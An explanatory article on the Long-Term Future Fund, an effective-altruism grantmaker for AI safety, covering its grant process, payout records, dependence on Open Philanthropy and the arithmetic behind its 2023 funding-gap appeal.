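# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to AI safety and its reported funding gap

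## The fund and how it chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected donations and gave them out in small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects working on the safety of artificial intelligence. It was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in February 2017. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Donors chose a fund by cause (global health, animal welfare, the movement itself or the long-run future), and its managers chose the recipients. EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new team.

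The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks of any kind, and they made some grants for work on pandemics, but their main focus was AI. When the fund announced a grant round in early 2025, they expected a clear majority of the projects they supported to concern risks from AI.

### What the money paid for

The most common grant was a stipend, which covered several months' living costs for someone with a research plan and no employer to pay for it. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list dozens in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for six months of training and research in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Other grants paid for retraining or study. Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to spend six months moving into alignment research, which aims to make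 AI systems do what people intend, and Hunar Batra received $66,046 towards a year of doctoral study at Oxford. Joshua Clymer received only $1,500, to rent processors for the experiments in one paper. The fund also made grants to organisations, including $98,000 to Palisade Research, then a new group that planned to show policymakers what attackers could do with AI systems.

People like these had few other places to apply when the fund began. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) says there were few other AI safety funders in 2017. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, told donors in an online question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020) that Open Philanthropy very rarely made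 grants below about $300,000. Private donors could not usually deduct a gift to an individual from their taxes, but the Centre for Effective Altruism was legally set up to turn a deductible donation into a grant to one person.

Employers also could not hire everyone. Adam Gleave, another manager, estimated in the same session that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year and still mentor their new staff properly. A stipend gave a promising but unproven applicant time to produce work that an employer could judge. It could also pay for things that nobody had yet shown to be useful. According to *Our grantmaking process*, from the ARM Fund, a sister fund run by the same team, the LTFF was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts.

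More funders arrived later, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has several evaluators rank projects and lets each donor decide whose rankings to follow. The FTX Future Fund gave away large sums in 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed that November. Demand for grants also grew, partly because of MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The LTFF had funded MATS, and MATS participants then applied to the LTFF for stipends to continue the projects they had begun there.

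The newcomers did not simply take over the fund's applicants. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at around 10%. This is only one person's estimate, but the manager was well placed to make it. Another manager gave a practical reason to expect little movement: the LTFF was making about 250 grants a year, and Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to assess that many more.

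### Who ran it

Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone at first. *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), by the Centre for Effective Altruism, explains that the Centre picked managers from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell because they knew what Open Philanthropy was planning and could fill the gaps it left. If they found no gaps, donors' money would add to what Open Philanthropy was already doing, which the Centre still thought was a good outcome.

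In a statement that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) published that August, Beckstead said the plan had been to make the grants that Open Philanthropy could not, with little extra work. Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas had since grown quickly, leaving fewer such grants than expected. Looking for others would have taken time that Beckstead thought better spent at Open Philanthropy. Donors had also grown impatient. Their complaint was the one in the title of a July 2018 post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. Beckstead made a last set of grants that month and left.

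A committee of five took over in the autumn, with Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* gives the main reasons for the change as more time to find and check grants and a wider set of personal contacts to hear about them through. Wage became chair in 2019.

Four people matter most for the later history:

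- **Asya Bergal** joined in 2020 and chaired the fund from February 2021 until the autumn of 2023, while also working at Open Philanthropy.
- **Caleb Parikh** led EA Funds, became interim chair after Bergal and headed the LTFF when it closed.
- **Oliver Habryka** stayed from the first committee to the end, and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong.
- **Linch Zhang** became a manager in 2022, later worked for the fund full-time, and wrote much of what it told donors about its decisions.

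Almost all the managers had other jobs. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that they usually spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. This was partly deliberate, because the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time doing the work it supported. The part-time arrangement became a strain after Bergal replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open. Bergal thought the change had brought in good projects that other funders never saw, but it also brought more applications and a separate deadline for each. The collapse of FTX added still more applications. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. Over the fund's whole history, the mean was 54 days because of a few very long waits.

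### From application to payment

One grant from the 2023–24 payout report shows how the fund made decisions and what happened when its managers disagreed. Alignment Ecosystem Development is a nonprofit that builds and maintains websites for people entering AI safety, including a map of the field and a large collection of answers to common questions. It was involved in about 15 such projects. A volunteer, Bryce Robertson, was already working on them full-time and wanted a paid position. The grant was $99,330, of which $66,000 was a year's pay for the equivalent of one and a quarter staff. The rest covered software, web domains and other costs.

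Anyone could apply through an online form without an introduction, and EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 up to $500,000 or more. The chair then assigned the application to one manager, the principal investigator. According to the fund's own description, which the sister Animal Welfare Fund quoted to its donors, the investigator read the application closely, often interviewed the applicant, and might look at earlier work, call referees or consult an outside expert. The investigator wrote a short assessment and scored the application from -5 to +5.

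Zero on this scale meant no impact, and a negative score meant the manager expected harm. Other managers could add their own scores. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023), the fund approved a grant if its average score passed the funding bar. A project could therefore score well above zero, and so seem worth doing, but not be funded.

The investigator for the Alignment Ecosystem Development grant strongly favoured it, but two other managers studied it in detail and doubted that it met the bar for funding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sceptics argued that the group had spread itself over too many projects. Some managers also worried that a newcomer whose first contact with AI safety was a mediocre website might think less of the whole field. Habryka was not very enthusiastic about any single project in the bundle, but had heard from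 many people whom the group had helped, and thought that good infrastructure often helps in scattered ways that are hard to trace. The managers voted to approve the grant.

Averaging scores makes that sort of result possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator gives a project 5 and two colleagues each give it 2. The average is 3, so the project passes a funding threshold of 2.5 even though two of the three managers scored it below that. The managers wanted this because they expected most of the good to come from a few unusual successes, and thought one person's strong conviction was a better sign of such a project than mild approval from everyone. The risk is that the enthusiast is wrong or too close to the applicant. A former manager, replying to Bergal's reflections, had come to distrust a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision.

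Most applications never got such a debate. By 2023, one manager usually assessed each application and the chair checked the result, so the average that decided a grant could be based on very few opinions. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Before the fund paid an approved grant, reviewers had to check it against charity law and the recipient had to sign the paperwork. The ARM Fund, which follows the same steps, reports that almost all approved applications pass the legal check. Because of these steps, the Long-Term Future Fund's records give separate totals for the grants it recommended and the grants it paid. Alignment Ecosystem Development received its money through Ashgro, a charity that administers funds for projects. Recipients later reported how they had spent the money, and managers looked closely at the results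 if a recipient asked for a renewal.

### The funding bar

In 2020 the managers used the bar mainly to judge quality. They funded whatever passed it, without explicitly considering how much money they had, and donations roughly kept pace. From late 2022 money was scarcer, and the managers also used the bar to ration it. Six invented applications, ranked by average score, show the effect.

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
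|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend for an experienced researcher | 4.1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| First-year costs of a new organisation | 3.4 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Compute for one paper | 3.1 | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Stipend for retraining | 2.7 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Tuition for a master's degree | 2.2 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Conference travel for a small group | 1.6 | $15,000 | $275,000 |

With $260,000 to spend, the managers can set the bar at 2 and make five grants. If they have only $150,000, they must raise the bar to 3 and make three grants. The retraining stipend and the master's degree then miss out only because the fund has less money.

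When the fund has less money, the average score of its funded grants rises from 3.1 to about 3.5, so a poorer fund can look more impressive. But a donor's money pays for the marginal grant, so the average is the wrong figure for a donor to look at. A $50,000 donation to the poorer fund pays for the retraining stipend, since the three better projects would have gone ahead anyway. Zhang and Parikh wrote their account largely to make this point to donors.

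The LTFF evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. Its managers did not claim any special insight into when money would do the most good, and they could not invest idle donations as aggressively as a large foundation could. Donors had also complained about money sitting unspent. A fall in donations therefore affected applicants quickly, whereas a fund with savings could have kept the same standard for grants through a bad year.

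The same table gives the funding gap, the shortfall that the managers announced in 2023. At a bar of 2, the good applications cost $260,000, so a fund expecting $150,000 is $110,000 short. At a bar of 1.5 the gap is $125,000, and at 3 there is none. The size of the gap therefore depends on which bar the managers think is right and how carefully they scored the applications on either side of it. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that managers took care over scores close to the current bar but were less exact about applications that would clearly pass or fail.

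## Payment records: the number, size and purpose of grants

The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds' announcement of the fund's successor. Yearly figures come from other records, which cover different periods and count different things. For 2017 to 2020, the table adds up the individual payouts that EA Funds listed. The later rows use the managers' own totals, and two of those rows overlap.

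| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant | Accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 1 | $14,838 | $14,838 | – | Payouts added up |
| 2018 | – | 9 | $1.01M | $112,500 | – | Payouts added up |
| 2019 | – | 50 | $1.76M | $35,200 | – | Payouts added up |
| 2020 | – | 34 | $1.45M | $42,600 | – | Payouts added up |
| 2021 | – | – | No total for the year | – | – | – |
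| January 2022 to April 2023 | Over 1,000 | Over 300 | About $13M recommended | Up to $43,000 | About 30% | Fund managers |
| March 2022 to March 2023 (overlaps the row above) | 878 | 263 | About $9.1M | $34,600 | 30% | Long-Term Future Fund |
| May 2023 to March 2024, recommended | 825 | 159 | $6.29M | $39,600 | 19.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| May 2023 to March 2024, paid out | – | 141 | $5.36M | $38,000 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
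| April 2024 to August 2026 | – | – | No published total | – | – | – |
| Whole life of the fund | – | Over 820 | Just under $35M | About $42,000 | – | EA Funds |

By 2022–23, the fund's managers were making almost eight times as many grants as in 2020. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* also gives 34 grants for 2020, so the early rows look reliable. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, then fell to 75 a month over the following year.

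The fund's acceptance rate fell between early 2022, when a manager thought it normal to fund about half of applications, and the period from May 2023 to March 2024, when the rate was 23.7%. Both figures exclude desk rejections, which are applications the managers turn down without a full assessment. The managers attributed the fall mostly to a shortage of money, which had raised the bar for funding, and partly to more spam. A manager thought a serious applicant's chances were significantly better than these percentages, because some people withdrew, the managers referred others to different funders, and some applications were clearly irrelevant to the fund.

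There are no separate totals for 2021 or for the 29 months from April 2024 to the closure, but subtraction gives a rough estimate for the later period. The periods with totals add up to about $22.6 million, using the longer of the overlapping rows and the paid-out figure for 2023–24. That leaves about $12 million for the two periods without totals. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, an appeal to donors, forecast that the fund would want to spend $3–6 million in 2021. If it spent that much, $6–9 million remains for the final 29 months, or between $220,000 and $320,000 a month. The fund had paid out about $490,000 a month in the eleven months before that.

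This sum counts all $13 million recommended in 2022–23 as paid to grantees. If some of it was not, the later total could be perhaps $2 million higher, but the pace would still be slower than before. Another sign of a slowdown is that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) described the LTFF as having been in "maintenance mode" while it looked for a full-time chair.

The charity accounts provide weak evidence of the same pattern. EA Funds was legally part of Effective Ventures, a British charity with an American sister organisation. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, the British charity's grants to individuals fell from £1.68 million to £0.76 million in a year, while the number of recipients fell only from 241 to 224. The accounts combine the grantmaking of all four EA Funds programmes (£2.58 million in the later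 year) and leave out the American charity, so readers cannot calculate the LTFF's own spending from them.

### Why the totals for 2022 disagree

The fund's grants for 2022 add up to about $10 million or about $12 million, depending on the method. Neither of the managers' own totals matches the calendar year, because one starts in March 2022 and the other runs to April 2023.

Even with agreed dates, a grant near a boundary can be counted in either period. The payout report for 2023–24 covers grantmaking up to 31 March 2024, but it lists eleven grants with April award dates, worth about $500,000. The managers had presumably approved these in March. A similar overlap at each end of 2022 could move that year's total by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

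The difference between recommended and paid-out money matters more. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, the public list that outsiders usually use, records grants that the funds recommended. In 2023–24 the LTFF paid out 85% of the money it recommended. If the same was true in 2022, $12 million of recommended grants would have led to about $10.2 million in payments, which is enough to explain the whole discrepancy.

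Some grants were also missing from the public record. Over the 16 months from January 2022, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. EA Funds also entered some grants in its database late. In December 2023 the database showed $4.8 million in 2022 grants from the Global Health and Development Fund, another of its four funds, and after an update it showed $11 million. A total for the LTFF could therefore depend on when the data was downloaded. These causes can all affect the total at once, and the published figures are not detailed enough to separate their effects. The 2022 total is therefore hard to state more precisely than $10–12 million.

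### How large the grants were

Stephen McAleese compiled figures on AI safety funding from the main funders' grant databases and found that the LTFF's median AI safety grant was about $25,000. The fund's published grants for 2023–24, across all subjects, have a median of $30,000 and range from $500 for a student's laptop to $275,000 for an interpretability research platform. The ten largest accounted for 31% of the money, and 39 of the 129 were for $10,000 or less.

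A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 account of its marginal grants calculated that the fund's grants ranged from $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. In the 2023–24 list, the 5th percentile was still $2,000 but the 95th was about $115,000, so very large grants had become less common, at least among those the fund published.

The typical LTFF grant was about a tenth the size of Open Philanthropy's and a quarter the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, both larger funders. According to McAleese's figures, last revised in January 2025, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's median was $100,000 and its average was $274,000.

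### How much went to AI safety

McAleese put the LTFF's 2023 grants at $6.67 million and estimated that about two thirds of them concerned AI safety, for a total of about $4.3 million. Using the grant databases, McAleese counted research aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse), but excluded work on fairness, privacy or jobs.

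The yearly total looks right. The 2023–24 payout report includes about $2.4 million in grants with award dates from May to December 2023, and unpublished or undated grants could add as much as $0.9 million. That would leave $3.4–4.3 million for January to April, when the fund was spending about $1 million a month.

Two thirds seems low as a measure of all the fund's AI work. Of the 129 entries that Zhang and colleagues published for 2023–24, 104 clearly concern AI and account for $4.37 million of the $4.99 million total.

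| Subject of the grant, 2023–24 | Entries | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 104 | $4.37M | 87.5% |
| Human reasoning and "rationality" groups | 3 | $0.23M | 4.5% |
| Biosecurity | 8 | $0.17M | 3.3% |
| Other subjects | 5 | $0.10M | 1.9% |
| Too vaguely described to classify | 9 | $0.14M | 2.7% |

If all nine of the vague entries were about AI, the share would reach 90%. But the AI grants include some that few people would call research, such as Robert Miles's videos, websites for newcomers, training courses and work on policy. Excluding policy, public communication and field-building (bringing people into the field) lowers the share to 68%. This is very close to McAleese's figure, so most of the difference probably comes from differing definitions. Two thirds is a reasonable estimate of the share that went to AI safety research, while a figure nearer 90% better shows how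 far the fund had become an AI fund.

McAleese also wrote that the fund had spent about $20 million since 2017, half of it on AI safety. By the fund's own figures, that total was out of date. Payouts to the end of 2020 and recommendations from January 2022 to April 2023 come to about $17.2 million, excluding 2021. Adding even the lowest forecast for 2021, $3 million, brings the total to $20 million by April 2023. By March 2024 it was roughly $26–29 million. McAleese updated the article in January 2025 with data for 2024, but the $20 million figure seems to be the total as of spring 2023.

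### What changed in the purposes

Beckstead made his last four grants in July 2018, all to organisations. Together they made up over 90% of the money granted that year. The largest, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. The others went to the careers service 80,000 Hours, to the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and to a research project at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

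The next committee spread its money more thinly and over more subjects. In 2019 it made 50 grants, mostly to individuals. Some were for AI safety research, but the committee also twice supported Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, and in 2020 it gave $50,000 to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different way of voting. The 2023–24 list shows much less spending outside AI safety. Almost half of the money that clearly went to other subjects was for rationality, mainly $140,000 for a coordinator of meetups around the world and $80,000 for Logan Strohl to write about methods of investigation. In its closing statement, the Long-Term Future Fund said it had narrowed its focus towards AI in its last few years.

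The number of people coming from MATS also changed. Sixteen entries in the 2023–24 list, worth about $477,000 in total, were for projects that people were doing at MATS or continuing afterwards.

Policy and governance work received only about 6% of the published money, even counting the grant to Palisade Research. When a reader asked why, a fund manager replied that the fund did not receive many applications on policy. The manager was not sure this was a bad thing, since the field had many good organisations and junior people could often get jobs in them instead of working alone on a grant. The fund also found it hard to publicise policy grants because of their association with effective altruism, so the true share may be higher than the published one.

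Interpretability was the biggest subject. About 32 entries, worth $1.6 million or nearly a third of the published total, were for interpretability research, tools or training. They included repeated support for Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years, and for Hoagy Cunningham. Both worked on sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can recognise as concepts. Anthropic published very similar work at around the same time.

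Zhang and colleagues thought this was some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, and believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft of the report strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was far more valuable than the independent work because only Anthropic's paper gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but wasn't convinced, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

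By then the managers had raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability grants. They still liked the research, but other organisations were now funding it and hiring for it, and the managers wanted to encourage other approaches to technical safety. They called the change mild to moderate, and it is hard to see in the list, where interpretability still received more than a third of the money in March and April 2024. The managers may have approved some of those grants before they changed their policy. Their reasoning shows that the LTFF saw its role as funding a subject early and becoming more selective once richer funders arrived.

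### The fund's share of AI safety money

By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million. The LTFF spent $4.3 million, about 5% of the three funders' combined spending. To avoid double counting, McAleese left Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF out of Open Philanthropy's total.

The share was probably smaller by 2025. At the rate estimated above, the fund was then paying out roughly $3–5 million a year. If the other two funders had spent no more than in 2023, this would have been 3–5% of the total after removing grants on other subjects. Two Open Philanthropy grants from 2025 give a sense of how far the field had grown: $2.3 million for AI fellowships run by ERA and $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends. Together they probably exceeded the LTFF's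 total payments that year.

The research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Commitments can cover several years, but the sum is not far below the LTFF's lifetime total of grants.

The fund looks more important by number of grants than by dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) told donors that, as far as it knew, it had made more small grants in 2022–23 than any other funder with similar aims. One grant of $2.3 million would have paid for about 77 grants of the LTFF's median size. Supporters emphasized the number of grants when the fund's share of the money was shrinking. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* defended this emphasis, arguing that other funders often accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record that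 a newcomer could not have.

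## Reliance on Open Philanthropy and the 2023 estimates of the gap

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's income, paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and employed the LTFF's chair. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supported effective altruism groups and projects, got 84% of its income from Open Philanthropy. Zhang and Parikh (2023) gave these percentages in a late August 2023 appeal to donors, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. Earlier that month Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had announced that they were separating, and the LTFF could no longer count on a fixed grant. The funding gap its managers reported was a forecast for the next six months.

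### What Open Philanthropy gave

The LTFF received $7.4 million in 2022, of which Open Philanthropy gave 40%, or about $3 million. The fund made $10–12 million in grants that year, so it must have spent a few million dollars of its savings, which left it with less in reserve when donations fell.

Open Philanthropy published its grants to EA Funds, but not how much of each went to the LTFF. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gives further details on pages such as *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022), as does Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's grant data.

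| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Infrastructure Fund grants | Longterm Wiki |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Grants by both funds | Good Ventures |
| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Infrastructure Fund grants | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | $573,000 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Grants by both funds, plus $150,000 for operating costs | Good Ventures |
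| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Grants by both funds and operating costs | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Grants by both funds and operating costs | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |

These grants add up to $25.9 million, but the LTFF probably received the smaller part. In 2022 it received $3 million, while the Infrastructure Fund received about $8.4 million (84% of $10 million). The total of $11.4 million is a little less than the $12.7 million that Open Philanthropy awarded the two funds for grantmaking that year, because the February award was meant to last two years.

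Open Philanthropy's percentage of the LTFF's funding has not been published for any year after 2022. Its December 2023 award was probably mostly matching money, because by 21 December the LTFF had used its full $3.5 million in matching funds and the Infrastructure Fund had used $1.3 million, which leaves about $0.2 million of the award for operating costs. In April 2025, Parikh and two leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Open Philanthropy did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking and that they did not expect this to change. Open Philanthropy's direct share of the LTFF's grant money was therefore zero by then.

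Open Philanthropy was still paying operating costs. If the January 2025 award covered one year and half of it served the LTFF, it was worth about $300,000 to the fund, or 6–10% of what the fund was probably paying out in a year.

### Shared staff and the decision to separate

Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming the LTFF's chair. Max Daniel, who chaired the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both worked there under Claire Zabel, who ran its grantmaking to grow the longtermist community (people who prioritize the long-run future). Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, EA Funds' parent charity, and met Parikh regularly to hear updates and give advice.

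Parikh described these ties in the *EA Funds organisational update* of 2 August 2023, but also played them down in some respects. Open Philanthropy's grants had come with few restrictions. As an organisation, it saw little of what the funds did, although the two chairs, Bergal and Daniel, saw a great deal. Both volunteered for EA Funds.

But Open Philanthropy could influence the managers without instructing them. Parikh recalled several conversations with managers who wanted to give its views more weight in funding decisions. Neither Parikh nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought this necessary.

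Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation in early 2023, a few months after the FTX Future Fund shut down. With that funder gone, many small projects depended on Open Philanthropy, either directly or through EA Funds. Parikh hoped that a more independent LTFF would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and would let the fund's managers pursue work they rated more highly than Open Philanthropy did. Each organisation also wanted some protection from the other's mistakes. Zhang and Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy was partly concerned about its reputation.

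Zabel, who contributed a section to the announcement, was more reserved. In Zabel's account, Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to exist in case it had blind spots, but it also wanted to keep its money for the projects it thought were best.

Daniel stepped down on the day of the announcement and Bergal planned to leave in October. Parikh began meeting a different board member. The new rule covered only chairs, so the separation was partial. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, pointed out in the comments on the announcement that Open Philanthropy employees could still be ordinary fund managers. Zhang and Parikh did not expect the managers' outlook to change much, though they hoped to share fewer of Open Philanthropy's errors.

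In late 2024 Zhang made independence part of the case for donating, arguing in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that the fund could support areas that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had dropped for reasons other than expected impact. Habryka was asked for examples of grants that the LTFF would consider but Open Philanthropy would probably avoid for fear of bad publicity. He suggested campaigns to pause AI development, a right-leaning AI think tank and research on whether digital minds could be sentient. These were guesses, since Open Philanthropy had not said clearly what it would refuse.

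### Why income had fallen

Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF about $4.4 million in 2022, or $370,000 a month. By August 2023 Parikh expected only $120,000 a month from them. Many of the fund's supporters held their wealth in cryptocurrency or technology shares, which had done badly. The collapse of FTX had also left other longtermist organisations short of money, so more of them were appealing to the same donors.

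The managers had done little to prevent the fall. Parikh admitted spending little time keeping in touch with donors, and estimated in a reply to a commenter that EA Funds spent something like 100 times as long evaluating and comparing grants as raising money.

The end of fixed grants probably mattered about as much. Open Philanthropy had awarded the two funds roughly $6.5 million in the first half of 2023. If half of that went to the LTFF, it was receiving around $500,000 a month, about twice what the new matching offer would add to donations of $120,000.

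### How the matching worked

Open Philanthropy offered to give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, for six months from 2 August 2023. It made the same offer to the Infrastructure Fund, with a separate limit. Open Philanthropy did not promise to continue matching donations afterwards, and said that any later match might be at a lower rate.

Open Philanthropy would not match donations from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and the reduction of existential risk. Zabel explained that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on the people who already dominated the field. The offer also required the two funds to keep operating broadly as they had before.

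The LTFF would reach the limit once other donors had given $1.75 million. The matched pool would then be $5.25 million, two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. The plan was meant to reduce the fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy, but for those six months it could raise Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income well above the 40% of 2022. Even if other donors gave the full $2.7 million that Zhang and Parikh wanted from them, Open Philanthropy would still supply 56%.

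The argument for the plan was that other people's decisions would now determine how much Open Philanthropy gave. Zhang and Parikh explained that under the old system, an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant by $1 and spend the money elsewhere. A donor who thought they were supporting the LTFF might in effect have been adding to Open Philanthropy's general budget. Matching removed that problem, at least until the matching money ran out.

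### Two estimates of the gap

Parikh's estimate of 2 August began with $1 million a month, the amount that the managers were confident they could spend on projects above the funding bar. Expected donations were $120,000 a month, and matching would turn them into $360,000. That left the fund $640,000 a month short, or $3.84 million over six months. Because every new dollar would bring two more from Open Philanthropy, donors could close the gap with a third of that sum, which Parikh gave as $1.27 million. ($1.28 million is slightly closer.)

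Parikh also used "funding gap" for the whole $1 million a month, so a hurried reader could have thought the fund lacked $6 million.

The larger problem was that the calculation ignored the limit on matching. Donors would give $2 million, made up of $720,000 in expected donations and another $1.28 million. Matching this in full would cost Open Philanthropy $4 million, but it had offered only $3.5 million. The fund would have been $500,000 short of its target even if donors had given everything Parikh asked for.

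Four weeks later Zhang and Parikh asked for about $2 million in extra donations. They had taken the limit into account and added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' operating costs, which Open Philanthropy had been paying. The table shows the two changes one at a time.

| Six months, in millions | Parikh, 2 August | With the $3.5M limit | With the limit and operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
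| Money wanted | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.20 |
| Expected donations | $0.72 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Matching on those donations | $1.44 | $1.44 | $1.44 |
| Funding gap | $3.84 | $3.84 | $4.04 |
| Further matching | $2.56 | $2.06 | $2.06 |
| Extra donations needed | $1.28 | $1.78 | $1.98 |

Zhang and Parikh rounded expected donations to $0.7 million, or $2.1 million with matching, and so reported a gap of $4.1 million. The managers had not found any more projects to fund in those four weeks. Of the $0.7 million increase in what they asked of donors, $0.5 million came from the limit on matching and $0.2 million from operating costs.

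The limit also made the last part of the gap much more expensive to close. The first $1 million or so in extra donations would bring the fund about $3 million, while the remaining $1 million would add only $1 million.

The added operating costs may not have been necessary. Zhang and Parikh were still discussing whether donors should start paying these costs, and Open Philanthropy's December 2023 and January 2025 awards both included money for them.

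### How firm the estimates were

After FTX collapsed, Bergal estimated a funding bar by looking at shortages across the whole longtermist field. The target of $1 million a month followed from that bar and was close to what the LTFF had spent in 2022. By August 2023 the managers were already using a higher bar because they expected to run short of money.

Not all of the fund's managers thought it could use another $4.1 million well. Zhang and Parikh quoted Habryka, who considered the next $1.3 million, including matching, among the best opportunities Habryka had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applications it would fund came from MATS participants who needed an answer quickly. But Habryka was "honestly unsure" about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a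 half of them, thought the fund could use an extra $2–3 million. Both views were quick impressions, but they came from people who had read the applications, and they suggest a smaller gap than the official one.

The income forecast was cautious too. Parikh had extrapolated from donations in a few quiet months to the end of January, although people give more in December. In the comments on the appeal, Zhang guessed that if the managers had waited until November and published an ordinary year-end appeal, donors would have given $1–2 million from their year-end budgets, or $3–5.5 million with matching. The matched total would have left a gap of $0.7–3.2 million against the $6.2 million target.

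Much of the shortage was therefore a matter of timing. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found this hard to believe. Maule argued that because many of the grants were stipends lasting 6–12 months, the fund could pay half at first and the rest once larger donors arrived, or borrow against the donations it expected. Zhang replied that the managers couldn't plan around money that nobody had promised, and that a researcher with only three months' funding would spend much of that time looking for a job. Zhang said the fund could borrow if donors made firm commitments.

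### Whether the matched money was additional

Zabel acknowledged that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants. Each $1 donated to the LTFF would therefore take $2 away from those projects. This differs from most matching offers, which imply that the extra money will go to good use only if someone else donates.

How much this matters depends on how good the other projects were. Suppose a donor thinks that $1 of Open Philanthropy's other longtermist spending does *v* times as much good as $1 spent by the LTFF. Donating $1 moves $2 into the LTFF and takes 2*v* worth of good from elsewhere, so the donation is worth

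1 + 2(1 − *v*)

times as much as an unmatched one. Zhang gave two examples that follow this pattern. If *v* is 0.1, the donation is worth 2.8 times as much. If *v* is 0.9, it is worth only 1.2 times as much. A donor who trusts both grantmakers equally gains nothing from the match, and one who prefers Open Philanthropy's choices should see it as a drawback.

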